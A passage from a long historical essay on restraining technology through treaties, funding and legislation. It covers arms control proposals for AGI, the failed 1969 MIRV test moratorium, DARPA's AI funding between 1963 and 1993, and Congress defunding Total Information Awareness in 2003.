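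According to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, Miller went further and argued that most states would break a treaty because they could do so secretly, even though all of them would be better off if everyone complied. He also feared that a state losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike. Punishment may not prevent cheating. Other countries can impose sanctions on a state caught building a bomb, but Shulman and Armstrong warn that a state whose AI had secretly begun to improve itself might soon be too powerful for sanctions to deter it.

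This argument is weakest in assuming that advanced AI could be developed in a garage. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied, as a plausible guess, that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which other states might detect without elaborate surveillance. For frontier models this now looks right, given how much companies like Alphabet spend on equipment. Their survey also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that progress in computing depends on a small number of very expensive chip factories, which no state could build in secret and any government could easily regulate.

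McGinnis's point still holds for work that needs little computing. Researchers can come up with better algorithms anywhere, and a military laboratory can adapt a downloaded model, as Chinese researchers did with Llama. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a model for a weapon or running a film recommendation service. Engineers have proposed technical ways to check what the chips are doing, but these require the owner's cooperation.

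Carl Shulman suggested using AI for the inspections. His *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) responded to writers who expected AI regulation to fail as, in their view, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had. Sotala and Yampolskiy report his idea that early AI systems could search mass surveillance data for signs of forbidden research. In another paper, he imagined machine inspectors that would have unlimited access to a state's secrets but could report only whether the state had broken the treaty. This would address the old objection that inspectors are also spies.

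But both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, whoever built it. Each would want to be sure that the other had not hidden an instruction in it to pass on more than it should or to overlook something. The states would also need fairly advanced AI before they could verify a limit on advanced AI. Shulman and Armstrong also mention the possibility that early AI gives some powers a decisive lead, which they use to enforce safety rules on everyone else. That might slow later development, but only after one side had gained the lead that the other feared.

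### Definition

Several writers argued that dangerous AI research is hard to ban because it is hard to separate from other research. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt argued that there is no clear boundary between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI (AGI), and that attempts to set criteria for one had failed. They also thought speculative long-term risks were unlikely to lead governments to regulate a technology that promises large profits in many industries. The sociologist James Hughes objected to using biological weapons as a precedent, because states that renounced those weapons kept their vaccine research, whereas he saw no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research. Joy had proposed that scientists swear an oath not to work on dangerous AI, but McGinnis argued that even willing scientists could not keep it, because they cannot predict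 which discoveries will matter.

Military and civilian AI are hard to separate now that Pentagon staff use the same commercial chatbots as everyone else. Governments designed export controls for goods that cross a border, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they are poorly suited to an intangible technology that keeps changing. A narrow ban would therefore let military work continue under a civilian name, and a ban broad enough to prevent this would block so much useful technology that governments would refuse it.

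Laws often set limits that don't match any natural boundary, though. Speed limits work even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 70 miles an hour. Negotiators could likewise limit something measurable that roughly tracks the danger, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, points out that arms control can also apply to a weapon's research, development, production, fielding or use, or just to certain features of it. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, doesn't require a definition of general intelligence.

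Limiting a measurable substitute for a weapon can encourage advances that the limit doesn't cover, a problem Congress considered during the Cold War. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) examined what a treaty could limit if nobody could count the warheads inside a missile, including the size of the silo and the weight the missile could carry. The committee's subcommittee on national security expected both sides to respond by pursuing whatever advances the treaty still allowed. A limit on training compute would similarly reward laboratories for finding methods that need less of it. Somebody would have to keep revising the limit, which is awkward for a treaty but possible.

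### Institutions

A government may fail to stop a weapons programme even when no foreign rival makes the weapon necessary. The services, contractors and laboratories working on the programme depend on it for money and careers. They also know more about it than anyone who might object, and secrecy adds to that advantage. If the people best placed to judge a programme also gain from it, few programmes will end on their merits. Hamlett (1990), in *Technology and the Arms Race*, adds that planners of strategic weapons have no usable definition of failure for the system as a whole, so each part of the system pursues its own idea of success without an effective check.

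The MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is a well-documented example. A missile with MIRVs carries several nuclear warheads and releases them one by one towards different targets. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the weapon's development, quotes Pentagon officials whose testimony to Congress contradicted the usual public explanation, that the United States needed MIRVs to get through the Soviet missile defences around Moscow. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, said the idea arose in 1961–62, when planners found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said the funding had begun before anyone knew about the Moscow defences.

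MIRVs had several groups of supporters with different reasons. Military commanders wanted to hit more targets. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to show that missile defence was futile and to resist the commanders' demands for many more missiles. An opponent who disproved one of these reasons still had to answer the others. In 1964 the Pentagon told the Navy's missile office to design its next submarine missile, Poseidon, with MIRVs and better guidance so that it could attack hardened targets such as missile silos. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky found that few people even inside the programme were fully aware of what this might mean for the missile's mission.

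Congress delayed work on missile accuracy by a few years but did not stop it. In April 1969 Laird asked for money to make Poseidon more accurate, then withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate. He asked again in the next budget, and Congress removed the money. By mid-1973 a new Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, had started further programmes to improve missile accuracy, and two years later the Navy was working on a wide range of such projects.

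Still, institutions also compete with each other, and some lose. By the early 1960s the United States had cancelled all its programmes for long-range strategic cruise missiles. The Air Force can be slow to want a new technology, as DARPA found with stealth aircraft. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, noted that branches of the armed forces whose missions MIRVs threatened had a rational interest in banning them. Someone trying to stop a military AI programme might find allies in a service that expects to lose pilots or budget to it.

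Such alliances have a drawback, as McNamara's shows. He did hold down the number of missiles. According to Potter's figures, the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in every year from 1967 to 1975. But during the same period it was fitting many of them with several warheads each, so the build-up continued in warheads instead of missiles.

### The record, and the attempt to ban MIRVs

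History has few examples of societies permanently giving up a technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben has cited China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's rejection of firearms in the 1600s and the more recent abandonment of the pesticide DDT. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. They found no case of people permanently giving up a technology with uses as general as AGI's. They still lean towards regulation, because many technologies have come under international rules and an AGI arms race seems to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

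In a 1986 study quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the political scientist Ted Greenwood made the narrower claim that no arms agreement had inhibited a technical change that the United States "actually wanted to pursue at the time of agreement" and could have achieved during the agreement's intended lifetime. He allowed that the SALT II treaty's limits on MIRVs might have held back some Soviet programmes. In a later article he gave more credit to the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. But he noted that this treaty ended one application of a known technology and did not stop any technology from developing.

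If Greenwood was right, his claim matters more for AI than for most weapons. Shulman and Armstrong observe that nuclear weapons were dangerous mainly when used, whereas an advanced AI could cause a catastrophe while its makers were still developing it. A treaty that banned only the deployment of such a system would probably apply too late to prevent this.

Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) had already examined at book length how the Pentagon decided to build that weapon. Critics of MIRVs made a simple arithmetic argument that a group of scientists first put forward in 1962. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. *The Origin of MIRV* calculates that a 50-kiloton warhead has a 62% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and three aimed at the same silo have a 95% chance, assuming that warheads typically land within about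 an eighth of a mile of the target. A missile with one such warhead therefore destroys 0.62 silos on average, while a missile with ten, each aimed at a different silo, destroys 6.2, so both sides would have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

Submarines weakened this argument because an attacker cannot easily find them. By 1969 they carried 29% of American strategic launchers but only 14% of Soviet ones, according to Potter's figures. The Soviet Union had more to fear from such an attack because most of its force was in silos.

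Opponents of MIRVs also needed a ban to begin before either country had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them. Each country could watch the other's missile tests from outside, but could not tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told the Senate that even on-site inspectors would need to look inside the missile or use something like X-rays, and that neither government was likely to allow it.

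In the summer of 1969, 113 members of the House of Representatives backed resolutions for a moratorium on MIRV tests, and a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs heard 15 witnesses on the subject. Its report that October found no firm evidence that either side had passed the point of no return. American tests were due to end in June 1970. There was no moratorium, and the United States deployed its first MIRVs that year, followed by the Soviet Union in 1975.

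The SALT agreements of 1972 strictly limited missile defences, which removed the main public reason for having MIRVs. The physicist Richard Garwin later recalled of the American side, "We did not really consider giving them up." Officials argued that the Soviets would never accept a ban when only the Americans had tested the weapon. Some witnesses had warned in 1969 that the Soviet Union, whose missiles were larger, would benefit most once both sides had MIRVs, and by the mid-1970s Schlesinger had the same worry.

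Verification was more feasible than the experts believed in 1969. Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors from each country could check how many warheads the other's missiles carried. The United States finished converting its land-based missiles back to single warheads in 2014, 44 years after it first deployed MIRVs.

The case fits Greenwood's claim but doesn't really test it, because his claim is about agreements that failed to stop a weapon the United States wanted, and here there was no agreement. To refute him, the United States would have to have signed away a weapon that it wanted and could build. But a government that signs has shown that, on balance, it prefers the agreement. If that means it no longer "wants" the weapon, no treaty could count against Greenwood's claim, because the claim is true by definition.

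The claim can be tested if a government counts as wanting a weapon when, before the talks, it had paid for it, tested it and set a date for deployment. MIRVs met all three conditions in 1969, so a ban that year would have been a clear counterexample. The 1972 limits on missile defence come close, because the United States was building a system called Safeguard when it agreed to restrict such defences to two sites. Greenwood could answer that research on missile defence continued, which it did, or that the country had never been sure it wanted Safeguard, which had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969.

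That vote shows another difficulty, which is that American policymakers rarely all want the same thing. In 1969 the Pentagon wanted MIRVs, while more than a quarter of the House wanted a moratorium on them. Greenwood's record is decent evidence that treaties do not stop a weapon while the people in charge are determined to have it, but not that they will always be determined. Anyone hoping to restrain a weapon by treaty has to change those people's minds first. The opponents of MIRVs had about eight months left to do so when the subcommittee published its report.

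## DARPA's money and the pace of AI research, 1963 to 1993

Funders can slow research by withdrawing their money, which is quicker than persuading a government to give up a weapon it wants, as the opponents of MIRVs had to do. DARPA could have slowed AI this way between 1963 and 1993, because it supplied most of the US government's funding for the field. It cut or redirected that funding several times, but never because anyone at the agency thought AI was dangerous.

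### The leverage argument

Suppose a funder pays for a share s of all the effort in a field and then stops. If others replace a fraction r of what it withdraws, total effort falls by

s(1 − r)

With s = 0.7 and r = 0.2, effort falls by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or 56%. With s = 0.02 and r = 0.5, it falls by 1%. These numbers are illustrative. The first pair resembles DARPA's position in the 1980s, excluding private money, and the second is closer to its position now that companies far outspend it. If the funder cuts its spending instead of ending it, s is the share of the field's effort that it withdraws.

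The fraction r is much harder to estimate than s, and it doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. If private investors are in a field only because the government is, they will leave when it does, and r will be negative. If a cut embarrasses another agency into spending more than the first one withdrew, r will be above 1.

For s there are some real figures. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, breaks down federal spending on AI research in the mid-1980s by agency. Adding its figures for basic and applied research gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

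| Who paid | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 77.6 (73%) | 187 (68%) |
| Rest of the Department of Defense | 11 (10%) | 42 (15%) |
| Civilian agencies | 17 (16%) | 45 (16%) |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

The table leaves out company spending. If companies spent as much on AI in 1984 as the federal government did, DARPA's share of all AI spending was about 37%. In computing as a whole, companies had already overtaken the government. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, puts the federal share of spending on computer research at about two-thirds in the 1950s and 15% by 1979. It adds that the government funded a different, longer-term kind of research, so company spending was not a straightforward replacement for DARPA's.

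Cutting effort also may not slow progress by the same proportion, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the last ones hired may add less than the first. If, as another illustration, progress grew with the square root of effort, the 56% cut above would slow it by only about 34%. The effect also depends on which projects stop, since a few usually produce most of the results. Researchers may also be waiting for something their field's funders can't buy, such as faster chips. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI.

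### Grants with few conditions

AI began outside the military. The workshop that launched the field, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. The Air Force did pay for an early success, the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in logic. IBM had helped several of the field's founders, but its interest cooled, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. If the government had pulled out in the early 1960s, r would probably have been low, because IBM, the most obvious private replacement, had just decided against such support.

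In 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, set up an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work together much more closely. Within two years ARPA was giving more to computer science than all other federal agencies combined. The office's budget rose from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970, according to the National Research Council.

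Most of ARPA's AI money went to three universities. At MIT, it funded Project MAC, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 and set aside roughly a third of its annual budget for AI. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, moved from MIT to Stanford in 1963 and started a laboratory there. Two years later ARPA gave Stanford enough to upgrade its computers and begin five large team projects. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later Carnegie Mellon University, Newell and Simon had relied on modest Air Force and Navy grants before receiving ARPA support, which Newell said was beyond their "wildest imaginings". A fourth centre, the Stanford Research Institute, began building a mobile robot called Shakey in 1966.

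The grants came with very few conditions. Researchers told ARPA in general terms what they planned to do, and after that, Newell recalled, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Licklider had justified the work to the military as a way to build better systems for commanding forces, but he defined AI so broadly that researchers could mostly ignore that goal. He also helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC and then apparently reviewed it alone.

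This arrangement gave a few officials great power over the field. A sceptic running DARPA or its computing office could do more to slow American AI than most members of Congress could. By the 1970s, a sceptic held one of those posts.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The ban was Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which authorised defence spending for fiscal year 1970. It is usually called the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The wording still allowed basic research that had a clear military use, although Roland and Shiman describe the amendment as a ban on basic research.

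Mansfield objected that universities had come to depend on the armed forces. In remarks reported in Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, he said that the Pentagon's request for 1970 would give universities $311 million for basic research, against $277 million from the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). He wanted the Pentagon's figure to be no more than a quarter of the NSF's by mid-1971. Congress could then decide whether to give the NSF enough to make up the difference, and he said it "would not be a national calamity" if it chose not to. He wanted to change who paid for science. He did not suggest that any of the research was too dangerous to do, and he was content for r to be 1.

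The Pentagon at first said that nearly all its research was already relevant and that it did not expect to need a new kind of review. Mansfield replied angrily that Congress did not pass laws as "futile gestures". The Deputy Secretary of Defense, David Packard, then ordered managers to write a statement of military relevance for every project and to end any that lacked such relevance.

Few projects failed the review. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, to check what had happened. According to its June 1970 report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the Army, Navy and Air Force rejected 434 of the roughly 6,600 projects that the Pentagon reviewed. The rejected projects had $8.8 million in 1970 funding, about 2 percent of the Pentagon's basic research budget. Most of that had already been committed or was for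 work in the services' own laboratories, so the services cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. They dropped a study of how to keep aircraft from hitting whistling swans and a 14-year project on preventing tooth decay through diet, which the Navy decided was of little use because most sailors left so soon.

ARPA reviewed 403 of its own projects and approved them all. Its director told Congress that the agency had already reviewed its research in late 1967 and early 1968 to make it more useful to the military. The GAO still questioned several behavioural science projects, including one that would spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for social scientists. Officials in the armed services admitted to the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant to the military.

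Budget cuts did more damage that year than the amendment. The Pentagon had to reduce its basic and applied research by 13 to 15 percent anyway. An Air Force official explained in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* that the budget was shrinking by far more than the questionable projects cost, and that the Air Force had used Section 203 mainly to choose which programmes to cut. Congress dropped the restriction the following year.

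ARPA had approved all its own projects, so the amendment did not directly end any of its AI research. Funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but officials changed how they justified it. Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office from 1969, recalled that the agency stressed AI's possible impact instead of the theory in its submissions to Congress. Managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results, and the office's budget moved from basic research towards applied work. Roland and Shiman say that basic research still had about 60 percent of the budget at the start of the 1970s and lost its lead later in the decade, while the National Research Council puts applied work at more than half by the early 1970s. The NSF took over much of the basic computing research.

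Mansfield's test worked out poorly for anyone hoping to keep AI away from the military. The Pentagon remained the main funder of AI, and the researchers it supported now had to say what their work would do for the armed forces. The test penalised research that was too far from a weapon, and a law to restrain dangerous military AI would have to do roughly the opposite.

### The speech programme and the first AI winter

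Researchers call periods when funding and interest in their field fell "AI winters", and usually date them to the mid-1970s and late 1980s. The first had both British and American causes. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no background in AI, wrote a survey for the British research council that was very sceptical of the field and especially critical of robotics. The Pentagon then set up its own panel, which included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute most. Lighthill's influence on this shift is disputed. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

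George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became DARPA's director in 1975, asked the same questions about every proposal, including what was new about it, how to measure its success and what the milestones were. He recalled a group of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get money to good people and not ask questions. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Under Heilmeier, the computing office's budget stopped growing and basic AI research lost funding, while AI that the armed forces could try out fared better. For example, he supported a simulated Navy command centre and computers designed to run LISP, the programming language that John McCarthy had invented for AI.

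The speech programme was the clearest casualty. Roberts had begun it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee whose chairman thought it impossible to make a computer understand speech. He hoped for a system that could understand anyone using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his advisers, including Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. Carnegie Mellon, the Stanford Research Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies held the main contracts.

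When the five years were up, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY had come closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, and DARPA's managers and the researchers disagreed about whether HARPY had passed. Disappointed with the results, DARPA ended the programme without paying for the second five years. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". Other critics of the decision said DARPA had imposed short-term goals on a subject that wasn't ready for them.

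Two of the researchers, James and Janet Baker, took their work to industry. At Carnegie Mellon they had developed a speech program that ignored grammar and meaning and relied on statistics, such as how often one word follows another. It used hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence that can't be observed directly (the words) from one that can (the sounds). In 1975 the Bakers moved to IBM, which kept working on continuous speech after DARPA stopped. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 and gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986. Dragon's software for natural dictation went on sale in 1997.

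The cut lasted about eight years, and IBM and a few other companies replaced some unknown fraction of DARPA's money. It is hard to say whether the cut slowed progress. The statistical approach of the Bakers and IBM turned out to be the one that worked, and most of the groups DARPA had funded were trying something else. IBM's system also still needed about an hour to decode a single sentence, and another $3 million a year would not have made its computers much faster. But the Bakers had developed their program on a DARPA project.

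### The Strategic Computing Initiative

By the end of the 1970s DARPA wanted to spend more again. Robert Kahn, an engineer who had helped to design the ARPANET, took over the computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. With DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, he planned a programme to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together, hoping to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. The timing was good because the Reagan administration was building up the armed forces and Japan had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer programme that alarmed Congress. DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. By Roland and Shiman's count, it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research over the next ten years.

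Each of the armed services got its own project. The Army's was a self-driving cross-country vehicle, the Air Force's was an assistant that would respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and the Navy's was a set of programs to advise commanders in battle. DARPA had cut funding for robotics and speech research in the 1970s, but within about a decade it was funding both again. A disappointed funder may change its mind once the technology improves or a rival appears, and both happened in this case.

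DARPA deliberately gave around half of the programme's money to industry, much of it to established defence contractors. Its planning document, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, called for "incorporation of the new technology into corporate product lines" and predicted that consumer electronics firms would create a market for machine intelligence at home. According to the National Research Council, the programme drew large amounts of industrial investment and venture capital into AI. New firms sold "expert systems", programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. Federal spending on AI outside the programme nearly tripled between 1984 and 1988.

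DARPA probably never had more leverage over AI than in these years. Some private funders had invested because DARPA had, and they might have withdrawn if DARPA had pulled out in 1985. Their withdrawal would have made r low or even negative for a while.

One group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, did want the programme stopped because it was dangerous. Computer scientists in California had founded the group in the early 1980s out of concern about the use of computers in nuclear war. They argued that nobody could rely on software to make decisions in battle, because nobody could test it in real war conditions, and that DARPA's promises would encourage commanders to trust it anyway. They also objected to the military having so much influence over what computer scientists studied. One of the founders, Severo Ornstein, knew his opponents well, since he and Kahn had written the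 technical parts of the winning proposal to build the ARPANET.

The group could publish and lobby but had no control over the money. Other scientists went further and boycotted research for Reagan's missile defence programme. DARPA's spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, so the objections to Strategic Computing did not cut off its funds. The objections may have made DARPA more careful about what it promised, but budget figures would not show that.

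### The second winter

The private AI industry was in trouble before the programme ended. Many firms sold expert systems that ran on expensive computers built specially for LISP. In the second half of the 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations, especially Sun Microsystems', destroyed the market for these machines. DARPA had contributed to this by funding the Stanford research that led to Sun's first workstation, and universities buying workstations with DARPA's money accounted for 80 percent of Sun's sales in its first year. Expert systems also proved brittle, because a small change in the facts or in working practice could make one useless. Contractors on the big military projects struggled to meet their milestones.

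In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, took over DARPA's computing office. He was sceptical of AI, especially expert systems, and preferred to fund technologies he thought were about to advance rapidly. Histories of the field often blame him for the second AI winter. The federal figures stop in 1988, too early to show most of what he did, but they include one cut to which the formula can be applied.

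DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while civilian agencies increased theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million. Civilian spending had already been growing by nearly $5 million a year. If it would have grown by that much anyway, only about $3.7 million of the increase replaced DARPA's $8 million, and r, the share of the cut that was replaced, was a little under a half. Counting the whole civilian increase as replacement would put r slightly above 1. DARPA's cut equalled about 9% of all federal spending on basic AI research, so the net loss after replacement was roughly 5%. This is a rough estimate from a single year, and it leaves out spending by companies. DARPA's applied AI budget rose by $15.5 million over the same period, so the agency had mostly moved the money from basic to applied research.

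Strategic Computing ended in 1993 without producing machine intelligence. According to Roland and Shiman, its managers dropped the parts that had not worked and continued the rest under a new name, "high performance computing", which aimed to solve "grand challenges" such as predicting the weather. Supercomputers survived this change much better than AI did. Poor results led to this decision, which mostly moved money from one kind of computing to another within DARPA.

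More money might not have helped. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that the programme ran into bottlenecks nobody could have overcome at the time. If that is right, DARPA could have halved its AI budget in 1985 and delayed human-level AI very little, because the computers that later made deep learning work did not yet exist. The cut might still have hurt the field later, since DARPA's grants also paid for graduate students, whom the field needed when those computers arrived.

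The military did get some value from the research. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 it used a DARPA-funded program called DART to plan the movement of troops and equipment, and a former DARPA director reportedly said that DART alone had justified everything the agency ever spent on AI. But DARPA's spending on basic research kept falling. The budget line that included its basic AI work went from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

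Meanwhile, companies were expanding their work on AI. The number of US patents related to AI granted each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, and private firms held the vast majority of them. Some of the growth came from new rules that made algorithms easier to patent. Even so, AI was by then part of ordinary commercial software, and DARPA could no longer stop it. DARPA had brought this about by training many of the researchers and paying companies to turn the research into products.

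## How Congress closed DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme

DARPA wanted its Total Information Awareness (TIA) programme to find terrorists by searching the records people leave when they travel, rent cars or apply for visas. Congress ended the programme in September 2003 because people feared what the government would do with it. None of the cuts to DARPA's AI research between 1963 and 1993 had come from such a fear. Parts of TIA continued in the intelligence agencies after the ban, so the case also shows how restricting research at one agency can displace it to others.

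### What the programme was for

John Poindexter, a retired vice admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, took the idea for the programme to the Pentagon with a friend shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and hired him to run it. Poindexter reasoned that terrorists have to buy and rent things to prepare an attack, and that these transactions form a pattern. The hijackers had taken flying lessons, paid cash for one-way tickets and received money from abroad. The National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program* points out that none of these actions was unlawful, but that someone who had connected them in time might have become suspicious.

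Most parts of the system were AI by any ordinary definition. Translation software would turn foreign broadcasts and documents into English. A program called Genisys would let analysts query many government and commercial databases without knowing where the information was stored. Another, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, would find connections between people, places and organisations, and learn to tell dangerous patterns from harmless ones. Genoa II would help analysts in different agencies work on the results together. Privacy software would hide names, restrict analysts to the data they had permission to see, and keep a permanent record to catch anyone who misused the system. The journalist Shane Harris explained in WNYC Studios' *The Watchers* that analysts would need a judge's order to see the names.

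DARPA did not plan to run the system itself. It tested the tools with an Army intelligence command, using artificial data and intelligence the government already held legally. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), an audit requested by senators, reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies had joined the tests or planned to. Pentagon officials also expected to pass the finished tools to law enforcement. Several of the likely users were therefore already familiar with the tools when Congress cut off DARPA's funding.

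A senior Pentagon official told reporters that TIA would cost $10 million in 2003, but that figure covered only joining the parts together. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* put that year's budget for all the office's projects at $137.5 million.

The same study examined whether the system could work when terrorists are so rare. Its example was a list of one million suspects, 5,000 of them terrorists, and a system that flagged 30% of the terrorists and 30% of everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 people for each one. The example is badly chosen, because one in 200 people on the list is a terrorist, so picking names at random would work just as well. If the system wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent, investigators would check about 11,450 people to find the same 1,500 terrorists, or roughly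 eight for each one. But some experts thought there were only hundreds of Al Qaeda members in the country. With 500 terrorists on the list, a system with the same 1% error rate would require about 68 checks for each terrorist found. DARPA replied that it would flag people only after several different checks, which might reduce false alarms but would also miss more terrorists.

### From press campaign to spending ban

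Newspapers took up the story in late 2002. William Safire, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, called TIA a "super-snoop's dream". Poindexter was an easy target because a jury had convicted him of five felonies over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal that the Reagan administration hid from Congress. An appeals court had since overturned the convictions.

Congress first set conditions on TIA. On 23 January 2003 the Senate approved by voice vote an amendment from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, according to Nextgov's *Senate votes to block TIA system* (2003). The final version gave the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence 90 days to report on TIA's spending, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy. Without that report, the research would lose its funding unless the president certified that a report was not practicable and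 that stopping the research would endanger national security. Agencies would also need Congress's specific permission to deploy any part of TIA or transfer it to another agency, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence about non-Americans.

A clause that Congress attaches to a spending bill in this way is called a rider. Riders give Congress strong influence over DARPA, which is funded through the annual defence budget, because a president can reject a rider only by vetoing the whole bill, including soldiers' pay.

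Work on TIA continued while the officials wrote their report, which they delivered on 20 May. By then DARPA had renamed the programme *Terrorism* Information Awareness. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explained that the old name had given some people the impression that the government would compile dossiers on American citizens.

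Congress closed the programme despite its new name. In July the House passed a defence spending bill that limited only TIA's deployment. The Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows that Ted Stevens, the Republican chairman of the Senate appropriations committee, introduced the Senate's stricter text, which banned research and development on TIA anywhere in the federal government. The Bush administration objected that this "would deny an important potential tool in the war on terrorism", according to vLex's *Senate votes end terrorism awareness*.

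Before the two houses could settle their differences, another project in Poindexter's office caused a scandal. The Policy Analysis Market would have let traders bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Prices in such a market serve as forecasts. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 20 cents, traders put the chance of the event at about 20%. The Pentagon hoped to enrol 10,000 traders by October, at a cost of $8 million, according to Reason (2003). The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on the project, remembers a more modest plan to start in September with 100 testers, each given $100 to trade.

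On 28 July two senators complained that the Pentagon was going to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The Secretary of Defense cancelled the project the next morning. Hanson says the accusation was false, and that nobody in Congress asked whether it was true or whether DARPA could drop the more offensive parts. DARPA did not defend itself. Poindexter resigned in August.

The market probably helped supporters of the Senate's bill in the negotiations with the House, though it came too late to explain the bill itself. In Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), Wyden said the market had given him a further incentive to get rid of TIA. In late September the negotiators agreed to end TIA's funding, and the House approved the result by 407 votes to 15, according to Global Issues' *Congress Defunds Controversial 'Total Information'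 Program*. The bill became law on 30 September.

### The ban and its exception

Section 8131 of the act provided that no money "in this or any other Act may be obligated for" TIA. It extended the ban to "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, according to the text in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Taken alone, that extension would have stopped another agency from taking over the work.

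But Congress exempted a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which it described in a classified annex and paid for from the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. The Senate's July bill had no such exemption for research. Readers of the act could see that some work would continue, but not which projects, who would run them or what they would cost.

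The negotiators ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately but let the agency keep two war-gaming projects, one project on detecting biological attacks and a group of projects on foreign speech and text. These made up nearly half of the office's planned spending, although Fox News' *Pentagon terror surveillance project sharply trimmed* described them as small and uncontroversial. In the Inspector General's projections, which run from about 2002 to 2005, they account for around $249 million of the office's $526 million, excluding the cancelled market. The true share was probably higher, since the auditors had no costs for two of the language projects. Most of the surviving work had been part of TIA, but the negotiators declared that it did not count as TIA for the purposes of the ban.

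### What moved and what ended

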